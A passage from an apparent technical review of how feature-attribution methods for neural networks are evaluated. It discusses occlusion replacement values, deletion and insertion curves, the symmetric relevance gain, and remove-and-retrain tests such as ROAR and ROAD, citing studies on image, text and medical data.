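If a network classifies half of the intact brain scans as "tumor" and half as "healthy", but classifies 90% of the masked scans as "healthy", the bias is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 = 0.37$. With no shift, it would be 0. It would also be 0 if the network swapped the two labels on every masked scan, because the errors would cancel out. The measure can also count a correct response as bias, since a scan with its tumour hidden should look healthier. In the experiment by Sridhar and colleagues, however, the shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

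Their remedy applies a correction, $Wz + b$, to the network's raw class scores $z$ without changing the network. The correction is fitted so that the prediction for a masked scan matches the prediction for the intact one. It reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, and worked best when fitted separately for each proportion of masked features. It can offset a general drift towards one class, but because it uses only the class scores, it cannot recover evidence missing from them.

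### A wrong mental state

In one brain imaging study, the replacement resembled a specific wrong answer. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, trained networks to identify mental states from scans, such as feeling heat on the arm or thinking about a former partner. In a forward test, they set up to half of the voxels (small cubes of brain volume) to 0, starting with the highest-ranked, and accuracy sometimes fell below chance.

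They explain that the altered activity may consistently look like a different mental state, so the network keeps choosing the same wrong one. If the states are equally common, a network that gives every scan the same answer is right at the chance rate. Accuracy below chance therefore means the output still depends on the true state, with the labels mixed up.

This makes their score harder to interpret. The score was the share of voxels hidden when accuracy first reached chance, a point they took as a sign that all the information the network relied on was gone. But if accuracy goes on to fall below chance, it passes chance level while the scan still contains usable information. An attribution can therefore score well partly because setting those voxels to zero makes the scan resemble another state.

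*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods in medical settings* (2025) describes a related problem in medical images, where the "missing" value may itself be a diagnosis because a dark or average region can mean healthy tissue. The researchers tried the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average of healthy training images. The results varied with the choice, and the researchers had no clear criterion for picking one, so they decided against using the tests in their setting.

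### False hits and false misses

An erratic response to the replacement misleads the two tests in different ways. Take the AND model with six inputs, of which A, B and C are relevant, and suppose that the network also breaks down whenever any two inputs are covered, relevant or not:

| Ranking | Forward fall, no breakdown | Forward fall, with breakdown | Reverse fall, no breakdown | Reverse fall, with breakdown |
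|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCDEF | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 2 |
| ABDEFC | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| ADBECF | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 2 |
| DEABCF | Step 3 | Step 2 | Step 2 | Step 2 |

DEABCF puts two irrelevant inputs, D and E, at the top. Hiding them in the forward test should have no effect, but the output fails at step 2, just as it would if E were relevant. The breakdown looks like a correct hit and makes a bad ranking look better. In the reverse test of the perfect ranking, ABCDEF, hiding F and E should also have no effect, but the output fails as if E were a relevant input ranked too low. This breakdown looks like a false negative and makes the perfect ranking look no better than ADBECF or DEABCF.

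Adding a random order to the test helps reveal the problem. If the forward curve for an attribution falls no faster than the random one, the fall is weak evidence that its top inputs matter. This comparison is not enough on its own, because the amount of disruption also depends on the shape of the map. A compact map covers one region with a single outline, while a scattered one leaves hundreds of small holes, each with its own edges.

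Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, suspect that replacing pixels with black, blur or the channel mean gives scattered attribution maps an advantage. With these replacements, SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered, came first on all the convolutional networks they tested. They show photographs in which hiding the pixels SmoothGrad ranked highest changed the network's prediction to something unrelated to the picture. In many cases, the standard replacements also failed to separate real attribution methods from random maps.

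*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) also raises the concern that a network may treat zeroed pixels as an additional object. To avoid large changes, its test alters every pixel very slightly, in the direction that most damages the network's prediction, then undoes these changes in an order set by the attribution. SmoothGrad still ranked first of 16 methods, so scattered holes cannot be the whole reason for its success. But this test may favour SmoothGrad for a different reason, since the small changes come from the network's gradient and SmoothGrad is an average of gradients.

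### Forty set-ups and their random baselines

Blücher and colleagues measured how far such choices affect the ranking of attribution methods. They used 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs and 40 set-ups, made from every combination of:

- five replacements: mean colour, a colour from the same photograph, patches from a random training image, classical inpainting and a diffusion model;
- four numbers of patches per photograph: 25, 100, 500 and 5,000;
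- two versions of ResNet-50 with the same design but different training.

In each set-up they ranked the gradient, the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, integrated gradients, the gradient times the input, LRP and a random order. The forward test produced 17 different rankings and the reverse test 23. Anyone promoting one method could have looked for a set-up that favoured it. For example, switching from training-image patches to diffusion swapped the contradictory results for integrated gradients, which then came last of three methods in the forward test and first in the reverse test.

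The occlusion set-ups were compared by hiding random patches and recording the probability the network still gave its original answer. This probability is called the reference-out-of-model-scope score, and a high value is taken as a sign that the replacement is reliable. Averaged over all steps, the score is the area under the random occlusion curve, so the reliability score and the random baseline are the same number.

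The score follows the network's probability for the original class. Using the highest probability for any class would be simpler, but it could count confidence caused by the replacement as reliability. For example, a patch from another photograph may show a cat, and black squares may suggest a checkerboard.

Diffusion scored highest. Patches from training images did badly; they came from real photographs but contradicted the visible part of the image. The network's training also mattered. When two ResNet-50s were given the same photographs with mean-colour patches, one lost confidence quickly, while the other, trained on much more heavily altered images, remained confident in the original class even when most of the photograph was covered.

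Plain colours and training patches were more reliable replacements when the occluded patches were large, because many small ones triggered the missingness bias. Inpainting and diffusion were more reliable when the occluded patches were small, because these are easier to fill convincingly. Overall, the choice of replacement affected the score more than the network or the number or shape of the patches did.

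In the least reliable set-ups, the random order beat established attribution methods in both tests. The most reliable set-ups gave the same forward ranking every time, while reverse rankings agreed most at medium scores.

However, a bad replacement can also score high. Replacing every patch with its own original pixels would give the highest possible score but hide nothing. Diffusion may lead partly because it restores content. The score also depends on how the network combines evidence. With 200 patches, for example, the baselines are near 0.05 for the AND model and 0.95 for the OR model, even though both respond sensibly to hidden patches. The score is therefore safest for comparing replacements on a single network.

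### Room above and below the baseline

The baseline limits how well an attribution can do in each test. Write $F$ for the forward area, $R$ for the reverse area and $B$ for the random baseline, all averages of a probability between 0 and 1. Blücher and colleagues define the gain over a random order as

$$G_F = B - F, \qquad G_R = R - B$$

The forward area cannot go below 0, so $G_F$ is at most $B$, and the reverse area cannot go above 1, so $G_R$ is at most $1 - B$. With a baseline of 0.2, a perfect attribution could beat the random order by at most 0.2 in the forward test and 0.8 in the reverse test. With a baseline of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3.

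A lower forward area is better, and so is a higher reverse area. The first version of the paper labels the forward area "higher better" and the reverse area "lower better", which conflicts with the definition of the gains, where a smaller $F$ gives a larger $G_F$.

The results from the 40 set-ups closely fit the argument. Blücher and colleagues measured the average distance between the curves of the different methods in each set-up. This distance correlated with the baseline at 0.88 in the forward test and −0.92 in the reverse test. The forward test therefore separates methods better when the baseline is high, and the reverse test does so when it is low. This is a drawback for the reverse test, because it separates methods best in the set-ups with the least reliable replacements.

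An additive network has no such conflict, because its forward and reverse areas add up to the same total for every ranking. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the random baseline for each test is half that total. Both tests therefore have equal room for improvement over that baseline, whatever value replaces the occluded inputs.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, provide a more recent example. They tested attributions for a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. "Black" and "white" were values far outside the range of any real scan. The forward areas were:

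| Replacement | Random order | Best attribution method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

The higher the baseline, the more the best method gained. With three classes, a network that ignored the scan would give the correct class an average probability of a third, and the black baseline of 0.355 is already close to that. The room for improvement is therefore the distance from the baseline to a third, rather than to 0.

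Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout led in every forward test by Poolpol and colleagues, who nonetheless stress that the ranking depends on the replacement. The two methods' scores differed by at most 0.010, well within the margins of error. Black patches had a clearer effect, making all the methods look about as good as chance. The network was right on only 57% of the test scans, and a more accurate one might separate the methods differently.

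### The symmetric relevance gain

Because the two tests have room in opposite conditions, Blücher and colleagues add their gains together:

$$\mathrm{SRG} = G_F + G_R = (B - F) + (R - B) = R - F$$

The baseline $B$ cancels, so the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the area between the reverse and forward curves. A random order scores 0 on average, and the upper limit is $B + (1 - B) = 1$ for any baseline. In the earlier five-step example, the SRG is $0.716 - 0.32 = 0.396$.

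Across the 40 set-ups, the SRG gave 7 different rankings, compared with 17 and 23 for the separate tests. The remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The SRG scores also varied less across set-ups. LRP's gain had a variance of 0.0110 in the forward test and 0.0128 in the reverse test, compared with 0.0005 for its SRG.

The cancellation explains why the scores are steadier, but not why the rankings are. Within one set-up, every method has the same baseline, and subtracting the same number from every score never changes their order. The rankings become more consistent because the test with more room for scores to differ has more influence on the sum. Suppose the baseline is high and method P beats method Q by 0.10 in the forward test but loses by 0.01 in the reverse test. P wins on the SRG by 0.09. If a different replacement lowers the baseline, P might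 lose by 0.01 in the forward test and win by 0.10 in the reverse test, and it would again win on the SRG by 0.09. With either test alone, the change of replacement would have reversed the ranking. However, the SRG doesn't show which test an attribution did badly on.

With 25 patches and classical inpainting, Shapley values computed with the same inpainting had an SRG of 0.47, followed by Shapley values computed with mean colour (0.40), LRP (0.35), the gradient (0.25) and integrated gradients (0.23). Using the same replacement in the attribution as in the test therefore raised the SRG of Shapley values by 0.07, but they beat LRP even without this match. In other set-ups, matching raised the SRG by between 0 and about 0.07.

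Picard and colleagues repeated the exercise with more variety, using 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods on 14,000 explanations of a ResNet-50. The replacements included random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The SRG ranking still changed with the replacement, and they judged it to be as unstable as the rankings from the separate tests. They attributed the difference from the earlier study to its milder replacements, which removed less information. Twelve methods also have more chances to swap places than the earlier study's six, so the two studies don't measure instability on the same scale. The SRG seems to be an improvement for moderate replacements on similar networks, but the choice of replacement still matters.

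### Hiding information without strange images

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove the information in the hidden region and leave an image that still resembles the network's usual inputs. They measured the first by how far the network's raw class scores fell, and the second by the distance, in the network's internal representation, to the nearest ordinary image. None of the standard replacements did well on both, and those that removed more information produced less ordinary images. The network also assigned a class with high confidence to several images made entirely of replacement.

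On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from ordinary ones, while most of the deletion score came from images close to them. A deletion curve usually falls early, so most of its area comes from steps with little covered, whereas an insertion test starts with everything covered. On the ResNet-50, insertion rankings changed less with the choice of replacement than deletion rankings did, but Picard and colleagues think this stability may reflect which methods restore a familiar-looking image fastest.

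Diffusion models produce familiar images but can fail to remove information. Picard and colleagues imagine a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the forward test hides it first, and the diffusion model fills the gap with more snow. The network's answer does not change, so the snow looks like a false positive. The reverse test hides the dog first, and the diffusion model may paint snow over it, which adds to the evidence for a husky. Picard and colleagues also show two very different masks, one of them random, that led to nearly the same repainted image and so would receive similar scores.

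Restored evidence delays the fall of the curve, so it can make a correct hit look like a false positive in the forward test and hide a false negative in the reverse test. A network that breaks down causes the opposite errors.

Picard and colleagues propose making a separate replacement for each network. They adjust an image until the activity in the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible, then fill the gaps with pieces of that image. This method removed more information than the standard replacements while staying closer to familiar images. Part of this success follows from the design, since the class scores are computed from the layer whose activity was minimized. However, a single patch of the image is not guaranteed to be neutral when surrounded by a real photograph.

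Cohen and colleagues instead have a diffusion model paint the network's second most likely class for the photograph into the highest-ranked patches. They count a success only if the network's answer changes to that class, so a change to another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", does not count. They hide between 10% and 50% of the image because, above 50%, the diffusion model often paints in a whole new object. This forward test distinguished attribution methods from random maps on all four networks, and on the convolutional ones it ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad above SmoothGrad.

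Unlike older tests, the new test also measures whether a region is a good place to paint a rival class. This favors compact regions with room for an object, and the diffusion model handles scattered pixels poorly. Cohen and colleagues report that their rankings match human preferences better than those of older tests, but people may prefer compact maps too, so the match is stronger evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

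Some recent methods learn their rankings from the tests themselves, so the replacement becomes part of the training. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce attributions that score well on deletion and insertion. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises the insertion curve directly to examine the risk that a partly covered image leads to the right output through different internal steps from those the network used on the intact photograph. Neither deletion nor insertion would detect this change, because both record only the output.

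Researchers still mostly use simple replacements. *What Pixels Are Enough?* fills hidden pixels with the channel mean in one reverse test, and with estimates from neighbouring pixels plus noise in a second evaluation that covers both orders. *MambaLIFT* (2026) uses mean colour as its main replacement, a choice made before the final 1,000 images were examined, and repeats both tests with blur on the same attribution maps. Fixing the choice in advance prevents a search for the replacement that most favours the method. A method's lead is also more convincing if it holds under both replacements, although mean colour and blur are mild compared with the noise and shuffled pixels that disrupted the rankings in the study by Picard and colleagues.

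## Retraining or adapting the network to occluded inputs

A researcher can retrain or adapt the network to handle occluded inputs instead of looking for a better replacement value. A network trained on photographs with grey patches should not classify a photograph as a crossword puzzle because of the patches, so missingness bias should shrink. However, the test then describes the changed network, which may rely on different inputs from the original.

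### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known test of this kind, called ROAR (remove and retrain). It is a forward test with extra training:

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test photograph.
2. In each photograph, replace the highest-ranked pixels, perhaps the top 30%, with the mean colour.
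3. Train a new network of the same design, from a random start, on the altered training photographs.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs.
5. Repeat with other shares of the pixels.

The reverse counterpart, keep and retrain, leaves the highest-ranked pixels in place and replaces the rest.

Hooker and colleagues ran both versions with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of food photographs, and a collection of bird photographs. With 18 attribution methods and five shares, this required 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each.

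Retraining made a large difference even when the replaced pixels were chosen at random. The original network correctly classified 76.7% of intact ImageNet photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but a network trained on such photographs reached 63.5%. The altered photographs therefore still contained plenty of usable evidence, and most of the accuracy loss without retraining came from the network's unfamiliarity with them.

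The paper, published in 2019, reported that three widely used methods did no better than random in ROAR: the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network). SmoothGrad did no better. Two of its relatives did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. The ImageNet accuracies below all come from networks that saw only 10% of the pixels:

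| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 70.4% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 63.3% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 53.4% |

The two columns show opposite results. Integrated gradients did worse than a random order when its top pixels were removed but better when they were kept. Its highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths were each more useful to a new network than a random tenth. VarGrad won the removal test by a wide margin, but its top tenth was less useful than a random tenth, perhaps because random pixels give a coarse view of the whole photograph.

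Hooker and colleagues put the keep results in an appendix and judged that version poor at distinguishing methods because most scores were close together. Their claim that the three basic methods always did worse than random in ROAR is slightly too strong, since guided backpropagation did a little better than random on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

### A different network

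ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, whereas an attribution is supposed to describe what the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features.

The artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining shows the difference. Each data point has 16 inputs:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}$$

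The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four of the 16 inputs carry the signal. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the other 12 inputs first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the inputs were gone, and they took this as the correct result.

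However, the original model does use those 12 inputs. They contain the same noise $\eta$ as the four informative ones, so a least-squares model gives them weights that help subtract the noise. Removing them damages that model because it loses this correction. A retrained model does not need them because it can cancel the noise using the four inputs that remain. Retraining therefore locates the signal correctly but gives the wrong answer about which inputs the original model depended on.

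Redundancy causes a similar problem. Suppose inputs A and D carry the same evidence and the original network uses only A. A correct attribution ranks A first and gives D a score of zero. When A is removed, the new network learns to use D, so accuracy does not fall and the attribution looks wrong. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that a random ranking can then beat the best possible one. They recommend recomputing the scores after each round of training for simple models that ignore some of their inputs, but consider this unnecessary for deep networks.

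Retraining can also change which errors a test detects. Even if the original network needs all of its relevant inputs, the retrained network may learn to predict from any one of them, as in an OR model. The two tests then swap roles, and ROAR responds to missed inputs. But the original network may never have used a missed input, in which case ranking it low was correct.

### Label leakage through the mask

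A retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted early on. For example, if an attribution method finds the pixels that show a dog, removing them leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the network can learn to classify as a dog.

Li and colleagues built an extreme case with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They made two versions of the dataset, each with 70% of the pixels altered in every training and test image. In one, the mask covered a central circle, where the object usually is. In the other, it covered the centre and a small region at the edge whose position depended on the class label. The original network's accuracy was only 0.24 and 0.29 on these versions. A network retrained with the label-dependent mask reached 0.88, while one retrained with the plain circle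 reached 0.60 according to the paper's chart, or 0.66 according to the caption. Either way, the edge region, which had nothing to do with the photograph's content, made it seem that the label-dependent mask had removed little information.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the photograph after its top pixels have been replaced. They split the information that a retrained network can use as follows:

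$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The test should measure $I(C;x' \mid M)$, the class information in the remaining pixels for someone who already knows the mask. $I(C;M)$ is the class information in the mask itself. The last term is the class information the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered photograph, and it offsets the leak.

Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and a good attribution always covers the object. The mask then determines the answer, so $I(C;M)$ is 1 bit. If the holes are plain grey, the mask is visible in the image. The last term is therefore 0, and the network still receives the full 1 bit although the object is gone. If the replacement made the holes invisible, the last term would be 1 bit and the total would drop to 0, as it should.

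To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, masks from integrated gradients with SmoothGrad gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full photographs. A small network could also identify nearly all the pixels set to the mean colour, so the last term offered almost no protection.

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the holes harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

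$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, the program solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot learn to spot the exact averages.

With this replacement, the forward and reverse tests agreed far more often. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and calculated rank correlations between the different versions of the test:

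| Comparison | Mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and reverse, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Forward and reverse, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, forward | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, reverse | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, for example, went from worst of four related methods to best in the forward test after the change, and remained best in the reverse test. The resulting procedure, ROAD (remove and debias), omits retraining because it now made little difference to the rankings. This cut the time needed to test one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

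Agreement between the tests does not prove that the rankings are correct. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so filling a small hole with the average of its neighbours can restore much of the removed information. Rong and colleagues also point out that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels.

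### An advantage for compact maps

ROAR favours attributions that remove whole regions. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed a random half of the pixels from every photograph in a collection of 200 bird species. A retrained network was right 71.0% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered, and 28.2% of the time when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle. Neither mask depended on the network, but the rectangle would score much better as an attribution under ROAR.

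They then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses neither the network nor the photograph, so it cannot add information about either. Even so, a Gaussian blur improved the mean ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, and the mean ROAD score in 78 of 81. The advantage therefore remains when the holes are filled less visibly, as in ROAD. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a smaller example on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own method's maps raised that method's ROAR performance to about the level of Grad-CAM.

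Blurring can also make a noisy ranking more accurate by averaging out errors, so a better score after blurring is sometimes deserved. The random rectangle result is clearer evidence of bias. Both findings cast doubt on whether SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad deserved their lead in 2019, because Hooker and colleagues observed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the photograph.

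### Negative scores left behind

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2025, published at AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor results of established methods. ROAR usually ranks pixels by signed score, so removing the top 90% leaves the most negative pixels, which count against the predicted class but may still be highly informative.

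In one of their examples with handwritten digits, the negatively scored pixels of a 7 form the shape of a 1. Suppose that this vertical stroke appears in all of 100 ones and in 40 of 100 sevens. Only 29% of the intact images with the stroke are then sevens. ROAR removes the stroke from the ones, where it supports the label, and leaves it in the sevens, where it counts against the label. Every image that still has the stroke is now a 7, so a retrained network can use the stroke as a perfect sign of 7, even though it was evidence against 7 in the intact images.

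Cai and colleagues present a theorem that such shared features always become more informative, but the proof uses an approximation and the claim is too general. For example, if three classes are equally common and a stroke appears in every 1, a tenth of the 7s and no other digits, the stroke carries 0.125 bits about whether a digit is a 7. After the removal it carries only 0.055 bits, because its absence no longer helps to rule out a 1. This counterexample does not affect the first example, in which the stroke is common in 7s.

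Parts of the object itself can also get negative scores when the attribution explains a probability. In a network with only the classes "cat" and "lynx", a patch of fur that raises the raw score for "cat" by 1 and for "lynx" by 2 lowers the probability of "cat". The fur then gets a negative score for "cat", although it is evidence for a cat, and it remains in the image after the removal.

Ranking by absolute value avoids the sign problem, and the 2019 results give some support to this diagnosis. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods, which gives the same ranking as taking absolute values, the methods went from worse than random to slightly better than random. They still did far worse than SmoothGrad-Squared, so the sign problem explains why they fell below random but not why the gap is so large.

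### Keeping and fine-tuning

An absolute ranking does not solve the problem of redundant inputs. If the original network ignored some useful pixels, those pixels get low scores, so they remain in the photograph and keep the retrained network's accuracy high. Cai and colleagues call all such leftovers residual information. They argue that ROAR implicitly requires an attribution to find every input that is useful for the task, which is unreasonable if the network never learned to use them all.

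They therefore prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels. This removes most of the useful pixels that the network ignored, so the result depends on whether the kept pixels are informative. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which trains the original network briefly on altered photographs. The most restricted version changes only the final layer. The earlier layers, which extract patterns from the image, stay the same, so the test remains closer to the network being explained. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this version is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

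The table shows accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed, averaged over five runs. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or photographs (CIFAR-10 and STL10):

| Dataset | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ROAR (lower is better) | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| MNIST | Keep and retrain (higher is better) | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
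| MNIST | Keep and tune final layer (higher is better) | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ROAR | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep and retrain | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Keep and tune final layer | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| STL10 | ROAR | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| STL10 | Keep and retrain | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| STL10 | Keep and tune final layer | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |

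In ROAR, every method did worse than random. Of the three methods, integrated gradients was the worst on MNIST but the best on STL10. In the keep tests, integrated gradients was the best on all three datasets, although when the network was fully retrained, its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 was within the variation between runs.

Cai and colleagues count this consistency in favour of the keep tests, because theory had led them to expect integrated gradients to win. Integrated gradients used the same baseline value as the test, which weakens this argument because the match may have helped the method. Label leakage is also a concern because it raises accuracy, which counts as success in a keep test. Leakage could explain why both ends of the integrated-gradients ranking beat random pixels on MNIST. Freezing most of the network limits how much it can learn from the mask, but the final layer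 can still link familiar shapes to labels.

They disagree with the 2019 conclusion that keeping pixels is a poor way to compare methods. They argue that the spread of scores in ROAR came partly from comparing signed rankings, which leave negative evidence in the image, with the unsigned rankings of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which do not.

The full proposal pairs the keep test with a removal test that ranks by absolute value and also tunes only the final layer. The score is the area between the two curves, much like the symmetric relevance gain. At 90% removal on CIFAR-10, all three methods were slightly worse than random in this removal test (between 19.7% and 20.3%, against 19.1%), so the two tests can still give conflicting results.

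On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well on ResNet-50, but on the transformer Swin-T its curves were almost the same as random in both directions. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposite effects may cancel along the path from the baseline. For example, with $f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives both inputs a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. Averaging over noisy paths restored the method's performance, which fits this explanation.

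### Training once with random occlusions

Retraining or fine-tuning on attribution masks produces a separate network for each method under test. A researcher can instead train one network with randomly placed occlusions and use it to compute and test every method's attributions. Because the occlusions are placed at random, the training masks contain no information about the label.

Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, set random pixels and small squares to zero in about half of the training batches. They then ran ordinary forward and reverse tests and measured the area between the two curves, using the raw class score. For a ResNet-50 trained on food photographs, the areas were:

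| Attribution | Ordinary training | Training with occlusions |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| SmoothGrad times input, signed | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

Training with occlusions improved the results for signed rankings most. After this training, hiding pixels in order, starting with the most negative, raised the class score, as it should. In the ordinary network, the same test lowered the score immediately, which Brocki and Chung attribute to the network's erratic response to occluded pixels. The test may therefore have made accurate signed scores look wrong.

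The new training changes both the network and its gradients, so some of the gain may come from a network that is easier to explain. Signed rankings also have more room to score well, since their reverse curves can rise above the starting value, while the curve for a good absolute ranking should only stay flat. The training lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 81.5% on the food photographs and from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet. A network trained on random holes may still respond erratically to the patterned holes that an attribution makes.

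Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid this last problem by never hiding more than one patch. They divide each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and fine-tune the network with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images. The in-domain single-deletion score then has three steps:

1. Blank out each patch in turn and record the drop in the raw score for the correct class.
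2. Add up the attribution inside each patch.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the drops and the sums, and average it over all photographs.

A perfect score is 1. On ResNet-50, the best general-purpose method was a version of integrated gradients, which scored only 0.25. BagNet-33, a network designed to add up evidence from small regions, scored 0.80 with its built-in explanation. Single deletions are most informative for networks like this, which are close to additive because they add up local evidence.

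Fine-tuning changed the network little. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and its probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The ranking of the methods also stayed stable when random noise or blur replaced the blank patches, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 respectively.

The score is this stable partly because it measures less. If a photograph contains two copies of the same evidence, blanking out either one leaves the network's output unchanged, so an attribution that correctly credits both loses points. An occlusion map made with the same 16 patches would score a perfect 1 by construction. The score also combines two kinds of error, ranking irrelevant patches too high and ranking relevant ones too low, which forward and reverse curves might separate.

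Hesse and colleagues also found that signed scores did better than absolute ones for the better methods. In the ordinary step-by-step test, absolute scores did better when the ranking stayed fixed, but signed integrated gradients did better when the researchers recomputed the scores after every step. They suggest that signs are reliable for small changes to a photograph and that magnitude matters more once much of the photograph has been removed.

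*F-Fidelity* (2024) still removes many features but controls how many disappear at once. It fine-tunes the network with random masks, then hides only a random part of the features that an attribution selects, so that the test inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. When attributions for images, time series and text were deliberately damaged by known amounts, F-Fidelity recovered their correct order better than earlier tests did. The score also stays constant over ranges of mask size, and the length of these ranges depends on how many features matter. If the attribution is faithful, a researcher can therefore estimate that number, which an ordinary occlusion curve does not give directly.

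*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model already trained to fill in masked words, so that it also classifies texts with words masked out. Performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets, and a statistical check confirmed that masked texts no longer counted as out-of-distribution. A developer can therefore deploy the adapted model and test explanations of it without switching to a different network for the test.

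## Whether the tests find errors that are known to be there

To check the forward and reverse tests themselves, researchers need cases where they know the correct attribution, so they can see whether a known error changes the curves. They have created such cases by setting a network's weights by hand, building data in which only certain inputs contain information about the label, and editing existing attribution maps.

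Designing the data is not enough, because a network may solve the task without using everything the designer put there. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network learned to tell the images apart perfectly. It still classified both correctly when given only the edge objects, but did no better than chance when given only the central ones. An attribution that scored the central objects zero would be correct for this network, but a researcher who trusted the design of the data would count those scores as false negatives.

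### Networks with hand-set weights

In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set every weight by hand in several small networks that read text one symbol at a time. In one task, the network decides whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d contains any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc, in that order but not necessarily side by side. Hao built two networks for this task, one that keeps running counts of letters and pairs and one that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. Both always give the right answer, so we know which letters matter. In "aacb", the two a's and the b matter.

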